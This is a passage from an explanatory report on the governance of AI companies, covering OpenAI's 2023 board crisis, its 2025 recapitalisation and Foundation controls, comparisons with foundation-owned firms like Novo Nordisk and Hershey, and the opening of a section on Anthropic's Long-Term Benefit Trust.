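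The board also gave people little reason to accept its decision. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Employees had even less information, since the announcement made only one general accusation. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way. A detailed explanation might have persuaded some of them, but it would probably have exposed Murati as the memo's main source. Toner thought that Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he suspected anything, so the directors told almost no one except their lawyers beforehand. This secrecy allowed them to act, but it left the staff and Microsoft unprepared.

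Toner said that people inside OpenAI heard early on that either Altman would return with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She thought this was a false choice, but each employee who threatened to leave made collapse more likely and gave colleagues a stronger reason to sign the letter. She added that employees who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to oppose him because they expected retaliation if he returned. An employee who privately supported the board could therefore have signed because it seemed safest, particularly once most of her colleagues had done so.

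Money was probably one of several motives for the employees' revolt, which the share sale alone does not explain. Comparing employees with large and small stakes would be more informative, but more than nine in ten signed the letter, so there are very few non-signers to compare with.

Money played a clearer part in making the threat credible, because Microsoft was prepared to replace the unvested equity that employees would normally have lost by resigning. Its $25 billion estimate works out to an average of about $32 million per employee, far more than the tender offer could have paid them, though the court exhibits do not show how much of this plan the staff knew about when they signed. Microsoft had its own reasons for the plan. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft". He was also trying to keep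 Altman and Brockman from joining a competitor.

### How staff and Microsoft overruled the board

The directors had voted to replace Altman, intending to keep OpenAI's staff. By Monday they could no longer do both. They could bring Altman back or keep control of a company that most of its employees had left. If the employees went to Microsoft, they would do much the same work for a company whose directors answered to shareholders.

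OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a charity that exists to make AI safe has no duty to preserve a company that makes AI dangerous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But closing OpenAI would have done little for safety if its researchers had moved elsewhere, and Nadella testified that Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

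The nonprofit had almost no staff of its own to rely on. Chan Loui points out that its original employees had moved to the for-profit company, leaving few people to defend the nonprofit. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The directors relied on Altman and his executives for information about the company, and after dismissing him they relied on the same executives to keep it running.

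Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also influenced who joined the nonprofit's new board. When Altman asked Nadella on Tuesday whether he would accept one candidate, Nadella replied "No", and Scott added "Strong strong no" about another. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to testimony in 2026. He pointed out that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board was legally free to do so, but the directors were trying to prevent a walkout that depended partly on his offer of jobs. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

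The rule against shares had the intended effect on the independent directors, who had no units to sell in the tender offer and acted while it was pending. But the rule did not change the financial stakes of employees or Microsoft. The board also could not easily have stopped people from leaving. It might have asked Microsoft, years earlier, to promise not to hire OpenAI's staff, but other companies would still have wanted them, and California law generally lets employees join a competitor.

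Altman later said in a podcast interview that the directors had been legally able to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that, when OpenAI's lawyer raised the remark at the trial, Altman clarified that the old board had rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors kept all their legal powers until they resigned. They used those powers to reinstate him because the employees, backed by Microsoft's money, could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

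## OpenAI's restructuring and the OpenAI Foundation's shareholding

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to abolish its profit caps. The plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop a release. But since 28 October 2025 the Foundation has also owned ordinary shares in the company, so it gets richer whenever the company's valuation rises.

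### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity, so its beneficiaries could not defend its control of the company themselves. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the restructuring plan emerged, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, ran his own investigation.

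On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Another campaign, Not For Private Gain, wrote open letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. In early May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. But in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

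Jennings says she and Bonta prompted the reversal. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also wrote that the company made several changes because of its talks with their two offices. The campaigners may have influenced the result, but the attorneys general could threaten to go to court. Both eventually let the revised plan proceed, subject to conditions. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and would not oppose the plan in court.

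### What the Foundation owns

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), which left about 47 per cent for other investors and staff. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

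This abruptly changed the charity's finances. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion, together more than the net assets of any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a *New York Times* article about the nonprofit's tax filing.

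The stake has almost certainly become more valuable since then, although the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI mega-sales* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). If the valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors bought about 14 per cent of the company. That would have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 per cent to roughly 22 per cent, worth about $190 billion excluding the rights to further shares. The percentage could be lower still, because new shares for employees would also dilute it.

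### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through a separate class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes the powers of these shares. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation can also remove them. The directors oversee the chief executive and the other managers. OpenAI can therefore sell ordinary shares to new investors without giving them any say over who joins its board.

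Both states' documents describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Shareholders might therefore also be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most new classes of shares with a vote on directors. It must also lend the Foundation staff, research and technology free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. This partly addresses a weakness of November 2023, when the nonprofit had almost no staff, but borrowed staff still work for the company and may own its shares. The Foundation has also hired more of its own staff in 2026.

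The Foundation keeps its powers over the company as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The attorney general could use that time to seek a court order but has no automatic veto.

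That makes the membership of the Foundation's board important. When the recapitalisation closed, the states required only one of its members, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to stay off the company's board. A second had to be off it within a year. All the others may sit on both boards, so they can appoint themselves as directors of the company and then review decisions they helped to make. But the overlap also gives the Foundation better information. The directors who served on the nonprofit's board in 2023 had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and people who attend the company's board meetings are less likely to be uninformed about such decisions.

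The California memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their fiduciary duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This training may help directors who do not know which duty comes first, but the bargaining experiments suggest it would do little for those whose judgement is already biased.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who qualifies. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 rules for the nonprofit's board, the memorandum does not mention directors' shareholdings.

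### The power to stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety when it develops and releases models. The company must give the committee an effective right of approval over actions related to safety and security. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model's measured risks fall below the thresholds at which OpenAI's rules would block the release.

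That last power matters in a case like the researcher's. If her model passes every formal threshold but shows behaviour in one test that nobody can explain, the committee may stop the release because of that test alone. It does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

The committee can act only if it finds out about the test. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. But if the researcher's managers leave the odd result out of the directors' papers, Kolter won't see it either. The Foundation could use its power to borrow staff to ask for someone to repeat the tests, but it would first need a reason to be suspicious.

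The conditions require only the chair to stay off the company's board. The committee's other members may be directors of the company as well.

### What directors may weigh on safety

The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance these interests. The rule also covers members of the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI had to write it into the company's certificate of incorporation.

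The hypothetical release in the opening chapter shows how much difference this could make. With a 12 per cent chance of disaster, shareholders as a group could expect to gain $28 billion while outsiders could expect to lose $120 billion. A director who balanced the two would subtract the shareholders' gain from the outsiders' loss, but OpenAI's directors must ignore that gain, so they could approve the release only if they expected the model to bring the public more than $120 billion of benefits.

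But nobody can measure those benefits precisely, and a director who wants to release the model can make a generous estimate in good faith. She might believe the release will speed up medical research, or that delay would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Both reasons concern the mission, so the rule allows them. She could also argue that revenue from the release will pay for safety research. The rule prevents directors from openly trading safety for shareholders' profit, but financial interests can still bias their beliefs about what serves humanity.

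Someone also has to decide which questions count as safety and security. Whether to hold back a model that can help people break into computer networks clearly counts. It is less obvious whether the rule covers a decision to expand quickly into a new market or to move engineers from testing to product development. A company could weaken its safety work through many such decisions without asking its directors to approve a dangerous release.

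### From profits above the caps to 26 per cent of everything

The nonprofit has given up its claim on profits above the caps and now receives the same fraction of every distribution as any other holder of that many shares. In a simplified example, the capped holders would have received the first $100 billion the company distributed and the nonprofit everything after that, whereas the nonprofit would now receive 26 per cent of every distribution.

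| Total distributions | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0 | $5.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $200 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms than the old ones if the company distributes less than about $135 billion, and worse if it distributes more. If a hurried launch would raise total distributions from $20 billion to $30 billion, the Foundation would gain $2.6 billion, whereas the old nonprofit had no financial reason to favour such a launch. Most releases involve sums of this kind, so the recapitalisation gave the nonprofit a financial interest in many decisions that previously did not affect its budget.

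The restructuring may have improved the nonprofit's incentives around extreme gambles. Suppose the company can either distribute $100 billion for certain or toss a coin for $180 billion or nothing. The coin toss pays $90 billion on average, so it is a bad bet for the holders as a group. The old nonprofit would have received nothing from the safe choice and $40 billion on average from the coin toss. The Foundation would receive $26 billion from the safe choice and $23.4 billion on average from the coin toss, so it has a financial reason to refuse the gamble. Its right to extra shares restores some of the old incentive to gamble, because that right pays only if the company's valuation reaches the milestone.

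The Foundation, however, is as exposed as any other shareholder to the danger described in the opening chapter. With a 12 per cent chance of disaster, the release would increase the value of a 26 per cent stake by $7.3 billion on average, while everyone together could expect to lose $92 billion. The Foundation would give the $7.3 billion away rather than keep it as private wealth, which makes the temptation harder to recognise. If its directors believed that each dollar of their grants did about $14 worth of good, as directors who fund medical research might well believe, they could conclude that the release benefited humanity overall.

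### OpenAI's argument for the shareholding

OpenAI presents the link between profit and charity as an advantage. Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. The Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The company and the Foundation share a mission, and Taylor argues that this makes the mission and commercial success advance together.

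This argument has some merit. A charity with $14 million can do little about disease or AI risk, while one with $167 billion could pay for research that no company has a commercial reason to fund. If OpenAI is going to make large profits anyway, the public is better off with a charity owning a substantial part of them.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to trust the Foundation's supervision. When the mission and commercial success advance together, the managers will already want to do what the mission requires, so nobody has to overrule them. The Foundation's powers matter when a delay would be good for humanity but bad for the valuation, and then the Foundation would lose money by doing its job. At a valuation of $852 billion, a delay that cut that valuation by 5 per cent would cost the Foundation about $9.5 billion.

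So far, though, a loss of that size would not force the Foundation to cancel any grants. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Its grant commitments then grew to $1 billion over eight months, and it has already paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025. Its directors could choose caution, accept a much lower valuation and still pay for everything they have promised, including the full $25 billion. Whether they will see it that way may depend on how ambitious their plans become as the stake grows.

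### Critics of the settlement

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but a staff revolt reversed it, and nothing in the states' conditions would prevent that from happening again.

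Weissman's claim is difficult to test by counting vetoes. A committee with real power might rarely block anything, because managers would fix a model before presenting it, so a lack of vetoes would not distinguish it from a powerless committee. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in 2026, but managers can make decisions like these without an order from the Foundation. Better evidence would be a release that managers wanted and the committee stopped.

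In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article critical of the deal, Page Hedley sees "silver linings" in two of the conditions: the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters, and the committee's power to halt a release. Hedley is a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters against the restructuring. These two conditions would also matter most to the researcher's case.

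Others doubted that anyone would enforce the terms. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement had many gaps. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" through a hasty deal. But Jennings, whose review had taken more than a year, described the negotiation as long and intensive.

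The California memorandum has more legal force than a voluntary promise. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court decides any disputes. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available to do so twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It must also notify the state before materially changing the safety committee's authority.

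Enforcement still depends on elected officials who have many other responsibilities. The conditions protect the Foundation's powers better than they protect the way it uses them. Officials can easily see whether OpenAI has replaced the committee's chair or rewritten its mission, but they would find it much harder to prove that a director who voted for a release was thinking about the share price.

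### Altman's money

NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no equity in the company and receives a salary of about $76,000 a year. His wealth comes largely from other investments, including Reddit, Stripe and the fusion energy company Helion. Forbes estimated it at $3.3 billion in 2026. Brockman was worth an estimated $25.5 billion, mostly because of his stake in OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that his own stake was worth $7 billion.

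A 5 per cent fall in OpenAI's valuation would therefore cost Brockman more than $1 billion and Altman nothing directly. If personal shareholdings were the main cause of haste, Altman should be one of the most patient people in the company. But he has led its efforts to raise ever larger sums and argued for removing the caps. That does not show that his judgement is biased, but it suggests that a chief executive can want growth for reasons that have little to do with his shares. He may believe the mission depends on growth, or want to beat his competitors.

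Altman's other investments could also give him an indirect interest. Helion, for example, might benefit if AI companies need far more electricity. Such an investment creates a conflict when OpenAI does business with the company, or when OpenAI's growth increases demand for what the company sells. Anyone assessing his independence would need to know about all of these links, not only that he owns no OpenAI shares.

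At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in 2026, Altman said that he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take equity. In an earlier interview he had called his decision to turn it down a "big trust-destroying thing", presumably because people looked for a hidden motive. NDTV Profit's account of the summit mentions no later grant. If he expected to receive shares eventually, he would already have a reason to care about their price.

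### The outcome of Musk v. OpenAI

In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to remove Altman and reverse OpenAI's restructuring (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had brought his main claims too late. These claims were that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict two days later.

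The jury did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose, because the verdict form required jurors to stop considering a claim once they found it was filed too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary, warns against reading the outcome as judicial approval of OpenAI's business model. For the same reason, the outcome gives other AI companies little guidance on how far a charity may go in turning itself into a business.

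The case continued on other issues. Musk and his AI company, xAI, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its rivals. The judge expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she asked for further arguments instead of dismissing them. OpenAI has brought its own claims against Musk and xAI, who denied them in August. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk's side wanted to appeal against the May outcome immediately. By mid-August the judge had not issued the separate final judgment that an early appeal would require, and his lawyers had not appealed.

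### Plans to list OpenAI's shares

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It said it had not decided on the timing and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's (2026) *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Brockman also said publicly that OpenAI should be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By the start of December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

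Meanwhile, the company was still trying to raise money privately. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it reduced the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation owns about 22 per cent, its stake is worth about $33 billion less at the lower valuation than at the September target, a difference larger than the Foundation's initial $25 billion commitment.

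OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. At that rate, a $20 billion funding round would last about five months. A safety committee that halted an important release shortly before such a round could put that funding at risk, even if none of its members owned shares.

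A stock market listing alone would leave the Foundation in control. Public investors would buy ordinary shares, while the Foundation would keep its Class N shares and choose the directors. But the market value of its stake would change every trading day, and anyone could see how much a delayed release had cost it.

A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell its shares. The California memorandum attaches control to the Class N shares and does not require the Foundation to keep any particular number of ordinary shares. The Foundation could sell ordinary shares gradually, invest the money elsewhere and still appoint the directors. If it sold half, a delay that cut the share price by 5 per cent would cost it half as much, and a disaster at OpenAI would no longer threaten most of its endowment. But a Foundation that planned to sell would have a strong interest in a high share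 price until the sale was complete.

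## What foundation-owned companies outside AI show

Charities controlled large businesses long before OpenAI existed, and researchers have compared those businesses with ordinary ones. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners and holds a controlling stake in a company. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where industrial foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) names the engineering group Bosch as a German example.

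Typically, a founder irrevocably gives the foundation shares in an established company, sometimes because no heir is able or willing to take over. The foundation collects dividends and can spend them on research or other charitable work, but it has no shareholders who could demand the money for themselves. It often holds a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reported holding more than 25 per cent of Novo Nordisk's shares and more than 70 per cent of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation also combines control with a minority of the shares.

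Industrial foundations and the OpenAI Foundation have different purposes, however. Thomsen and colleagues define an industrial foundation as one whose most important goal is to preserve a company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes include keeping the Novo companies financially and strategically stable, as well as supporting science and humanitarian causes (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*). OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, which could in principle require the OpenAI Foundation to let the company shrink or fail.

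### Profits and time horizons

Economic theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) gives two reasons: board members with weaker profit incentives may monitor managers less closely, and a company that cannot sell shares freely may run short of capital.

The profit figures mostly contradict this. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, examined the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. He later studied 318 listed companies between 2000 and 2020, comparing foundation-owned firms with family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned firms were again more profitable, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm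 Performance*, a business school's account of his talk. But *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially than matched family firms. Together these studies suggest that a company can do well under a charity's control, but not that the control is the reason.

In a 2018 study of time horizons, Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned Danish firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others, leaving out financial companies and very small firms. About 40 per cent of the comparison firms were family firms, defined as those in which a family owned at least 5 per cent.

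| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Share of assets financed by owners' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |

Foundation-owned firms carry substantially less debt, which helps a company survive a bad year. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, Thomsen and colleagues still found that owners' money financed 11 percentage points more of the assets in foundation-owned firms, and 6 points more than in family firms.

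The difference in long-term behaviour is much smaller. The index combines nine measures of investment, employment and finance, and finance accounts for most of the gap. Foundation-owned firms scored no better on employment. They scored slightly higher on investment than other firms in general but lower than other large firms. So the index is stronger evidence of careful finances than of willingness to spend money on the distant future.

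Foundation owners also appear to have responded to losses. After adjusting for the number of managers, the study found that fewer senior managers left foundation-owned firms overall than other firms. But after a loss-making year, foundation-owned firms had about 0.11 extra departures each, compared with 0.03 at other firms. The data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, and the difference was not statistically clear among large firms.

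Some of the people and money behind this research come from the foundations. The Carlsberg Foundation funds a project on how such foundations govern companies and contribute to society, which it describes in *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the Novo Nordisk Foundation, is an adjunct professor at the Copenhagen Business School centre where Thomsen works, according to Novo Nordisk's *Lars Rebien Sørensen*. Neither link shows that the results are wrong, but more studies by people without such links would be useful.

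### Why the survival figures flatter foundations

A foundation usually acquires a company that has already succeeded. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a typical entrepreneur might hand over the shares about 30 years after starting the business. Companies that fail before then never become foundation-owned, so their failures all count against other kinds of owner.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 200 survive to age 30, and foundations then take over 20 of those. Over the next ten years, half of the survivors close, whoever owns them. Ten of the 20 foundation-owned companies (50 per cent) reach age 40, compared with 90 of the other 980 (9 per cent), because 800 of the 980 had closed before age 30. Foundation ownership appears to make survival more than five times as likely, although it had no effect.

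Starting the comparison at age 30 removes this distortion, but a large gap remains. Of the firms that survived to age 30, about 80 per cent of those not owned by a foundation no longer existed by age 60, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones.

But founders also choose which companies to give away. A founder who has run a company cautiously for decades, with little debt and steady profits, may pick a foundation because it suits that kind of company, in which case the caution came before the foundation. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that causation may partly run this way, and they advise against forcing companies to adopt the structure. The best test would compare companies that got a foundation owner for reasons unrelated to how they were run, such as a founder's sudden death without heirs, with similar companies that didn't get one.

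### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to overrule the company's board. Novo Nordisk had pioneered a new class of weight-loss drugs and briefly became the most valuable company in Europe, but then lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reports that by October its shares had fallen 56 per cent in a year.

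The Novo Nordisk Foundation first intervened in May, when it asked for more representation on the board and said the company needed to change its chief executive faster. The company then announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would step down. Sørensen, who had been chief executive from 2000 to 2016, joined the board as an observer. In the Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, he cited market challenges and the falling share price as reasons for the Foundation's interest. Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August and planned to cut 11 per cent of the workforce.

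In October the Foundation and the board disagreed over who should sit on the board. The chair, Helge Lund, said in an announcement by Novo Nordisk (2025) that the directors had proposed adding a few people with particular skills while keeping some continuity. The Foundation wanted a more extensive change before the annual meeting in March. Lund and six other directors stepped down because the Foundation controlled most of the votes. On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair.

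The motive was commercial. Sørensen told analysts that the two sides had disagreed about "speed and scope", and that the old board had perhaps been too slow to see how the American market was changing. The Foundation said it wanted the company to regain its growth momentum. Neither side gave the safety of the company's drugs as a reason. An HSBC analyst quoted by Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen compared the Foundation's behaviour to an activist investor's, a shareholder who pushes a company to change to raise its share price.

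The Foundation had a lot of money at stake. Norway's sovereign wealth fund held 1.79 per cent of Novo Nordisk at the end of June 2025, worth $5.54 billion, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). At that price a 25 per cent stake was worth about $77 billion, and a further 10 per cent fall in the shares would have cost its holder $7.7 billion. The Foundation's directors could not keep any of this money for themselves, but they still treated the share price as a reason to act.

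The Novo Nordisk Foundation seems to have used its control much more effectively than OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman. The Foundation got its way in under a month, and its choice of chair lasted. But it was supporting the chief executive against the board, whereas OpenAI's directors had dismissed a chief executive whom most of the staff wanted back. Another company also couldn't have offered jobs to all of Novo Nordisk's 78,400 employees over a weekend. And because the Foundation was trying to restore growth, it wasn't asking other investors to give up money for the public's benefit. A foundation that can win that kind of dispute might still lose one over a profitable product that it considers dangerous.

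Some investors and at least one other foundation disliked the result for a different reason, which is that Sørensen now chairs both the owner and the company. Norway's fund abstained from the November vote and again in March 2026, when it cited concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Novo Nordisk's arrangement is meant to last two or three years, whereas OpenAI's rules permanently allow an even larger overlap between its foundation and company boards.

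### Pennsylvania stops the sale of Hershey

The Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted to change a company it intended to keep, whereas the charitable trust that controlled Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company in 2002. Milton Hershey had left his fortune to the trust, which supports a boarding school for poor children. The trust held about 31 per cent of the company's shares and 77 per cent of the votes, and more than half of its wealth depended on the company. Its trustees wanted to spread the risk, as a financial adviser would normally recommend.

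The plan became public in July. Employees and residents of Hershey, the Pennsylvania town that grew up around the factory, protested that a buyer might close plants and cut jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was also running for governor, asked the county court that supervises charitable trusts to stop the sale. He argued that charities exist ultimately for the public's benefit and that the sale would harm the local community. The court temporarily blocked the sale in early September. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion, but on 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject the offers and keep the company.

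Fisher's intervention protected jobs in the town, but it also kept the school's money concentrated in one company and cost the school the premium a buyer would have paid. Fisher was running for governor, so he had an obvious interest in pleasing worried local voters. That doesn't make his legal argument wrong, but it means the official who checked the trustees had a possible political bias of his own.

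An attorney general stopped a controlling charity about six weeks after its plan became public, which is encouraging for OpenAI. California is entitled to advance notice before the OpenAI Foundation consents to a change of control, so it could bring a similar challenge, though it might have to move quickly. It is less encouraging that the trustees were ready to give up control after decades of ownership and reconsidered only after a court order. Some of the stability of charitable ownership may therefore come from outside supervision. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that such supervision varies between countries and that foundation boards can escape scrutiny without it.

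### Patience and the judgement of danger

A patient owner gives more weight to distant costs. Suppose a product would earn a company $1 billion now and lead to $3 billion in compensation claims in 15 years. An owner who discounts future money at 10 per cent a year values those claims at $718 million today, so they sell the product. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the claims are worth $1.67 billion today, which is more than the product would earn, so the owner would not sell it. If foundations have longer horizons than other owners, they should avoid some harmful products that those owners would sell.

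Patience gives an owner a reason to hold back a harmful product only if the company eventually pays for the harm. If outsiders bear the $3 billion in harm without compensation, as they might for much of the damage from the worst AI disasters, patience gives neither owner that reason. A foundation would then have to refuse the product for the public's sake, and the long survival and low debt of foundation-owned companies don't show whether it would.

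They also don't show how accurately a foundation would judge the danger. Thomsen and colleagues measured debt, investment, management changes and survival, but not whether owners noticed hazards early or played down worrying results. A more relevant study might compare how quickly foundation-owned and other companies warned the public about drugs that turned out to be harmful, or withdrew them. Foundation directors could be less biased than other owners because they have no personal shares. But many have spent years with the company, and the experiments with law students suggest that taking a side can distort judgement even when no money is involved.

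OpenAI also lacks the cash flow that probably helps Danish foundations to be patient. Thomsen and colleagues write that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth themselves. Such a company can accept a bad year without asking investors for permission. OpenAI still depends on new investors, so its Foundation cannot give the directors it appoints the same freedom.

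## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The foundations behind Novo Nordisk and OpenAI own large stakes in those companies, so they lose money when the share price falls. Anthropic tried to give power over its board to overseers with no such stake. Since 2023, a small group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has had the right to elect some of the company's directors. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the special share that carries their votes pays nothing, so they would lose no money if a delayed release cut the company's valuation. But they may not be able to delay a release, because Anthropic's rules for operating as a listed company give its founders a say over the board seat that could cast the deciding vote when directors are divided.

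### The 2023 design

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created the Trust, but it thought this legal form did too little because directors of such a company still answer only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. It expected AI to have unusually large externalities, meaning costs and benefits that fall on people who took no part in a transaction. For example, people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot bargain over its release. Anthropic wanted a majority of its directors to answer to somebody who would take those people into account.

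The plan for the Trust dates to 2021, when Anthropic's early investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan before the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. It then created a class of shares, Class T, which only the Trust may hold. These shares let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. They carry no economic rights, so the trustees receive no dividends from them and cannot sell them.

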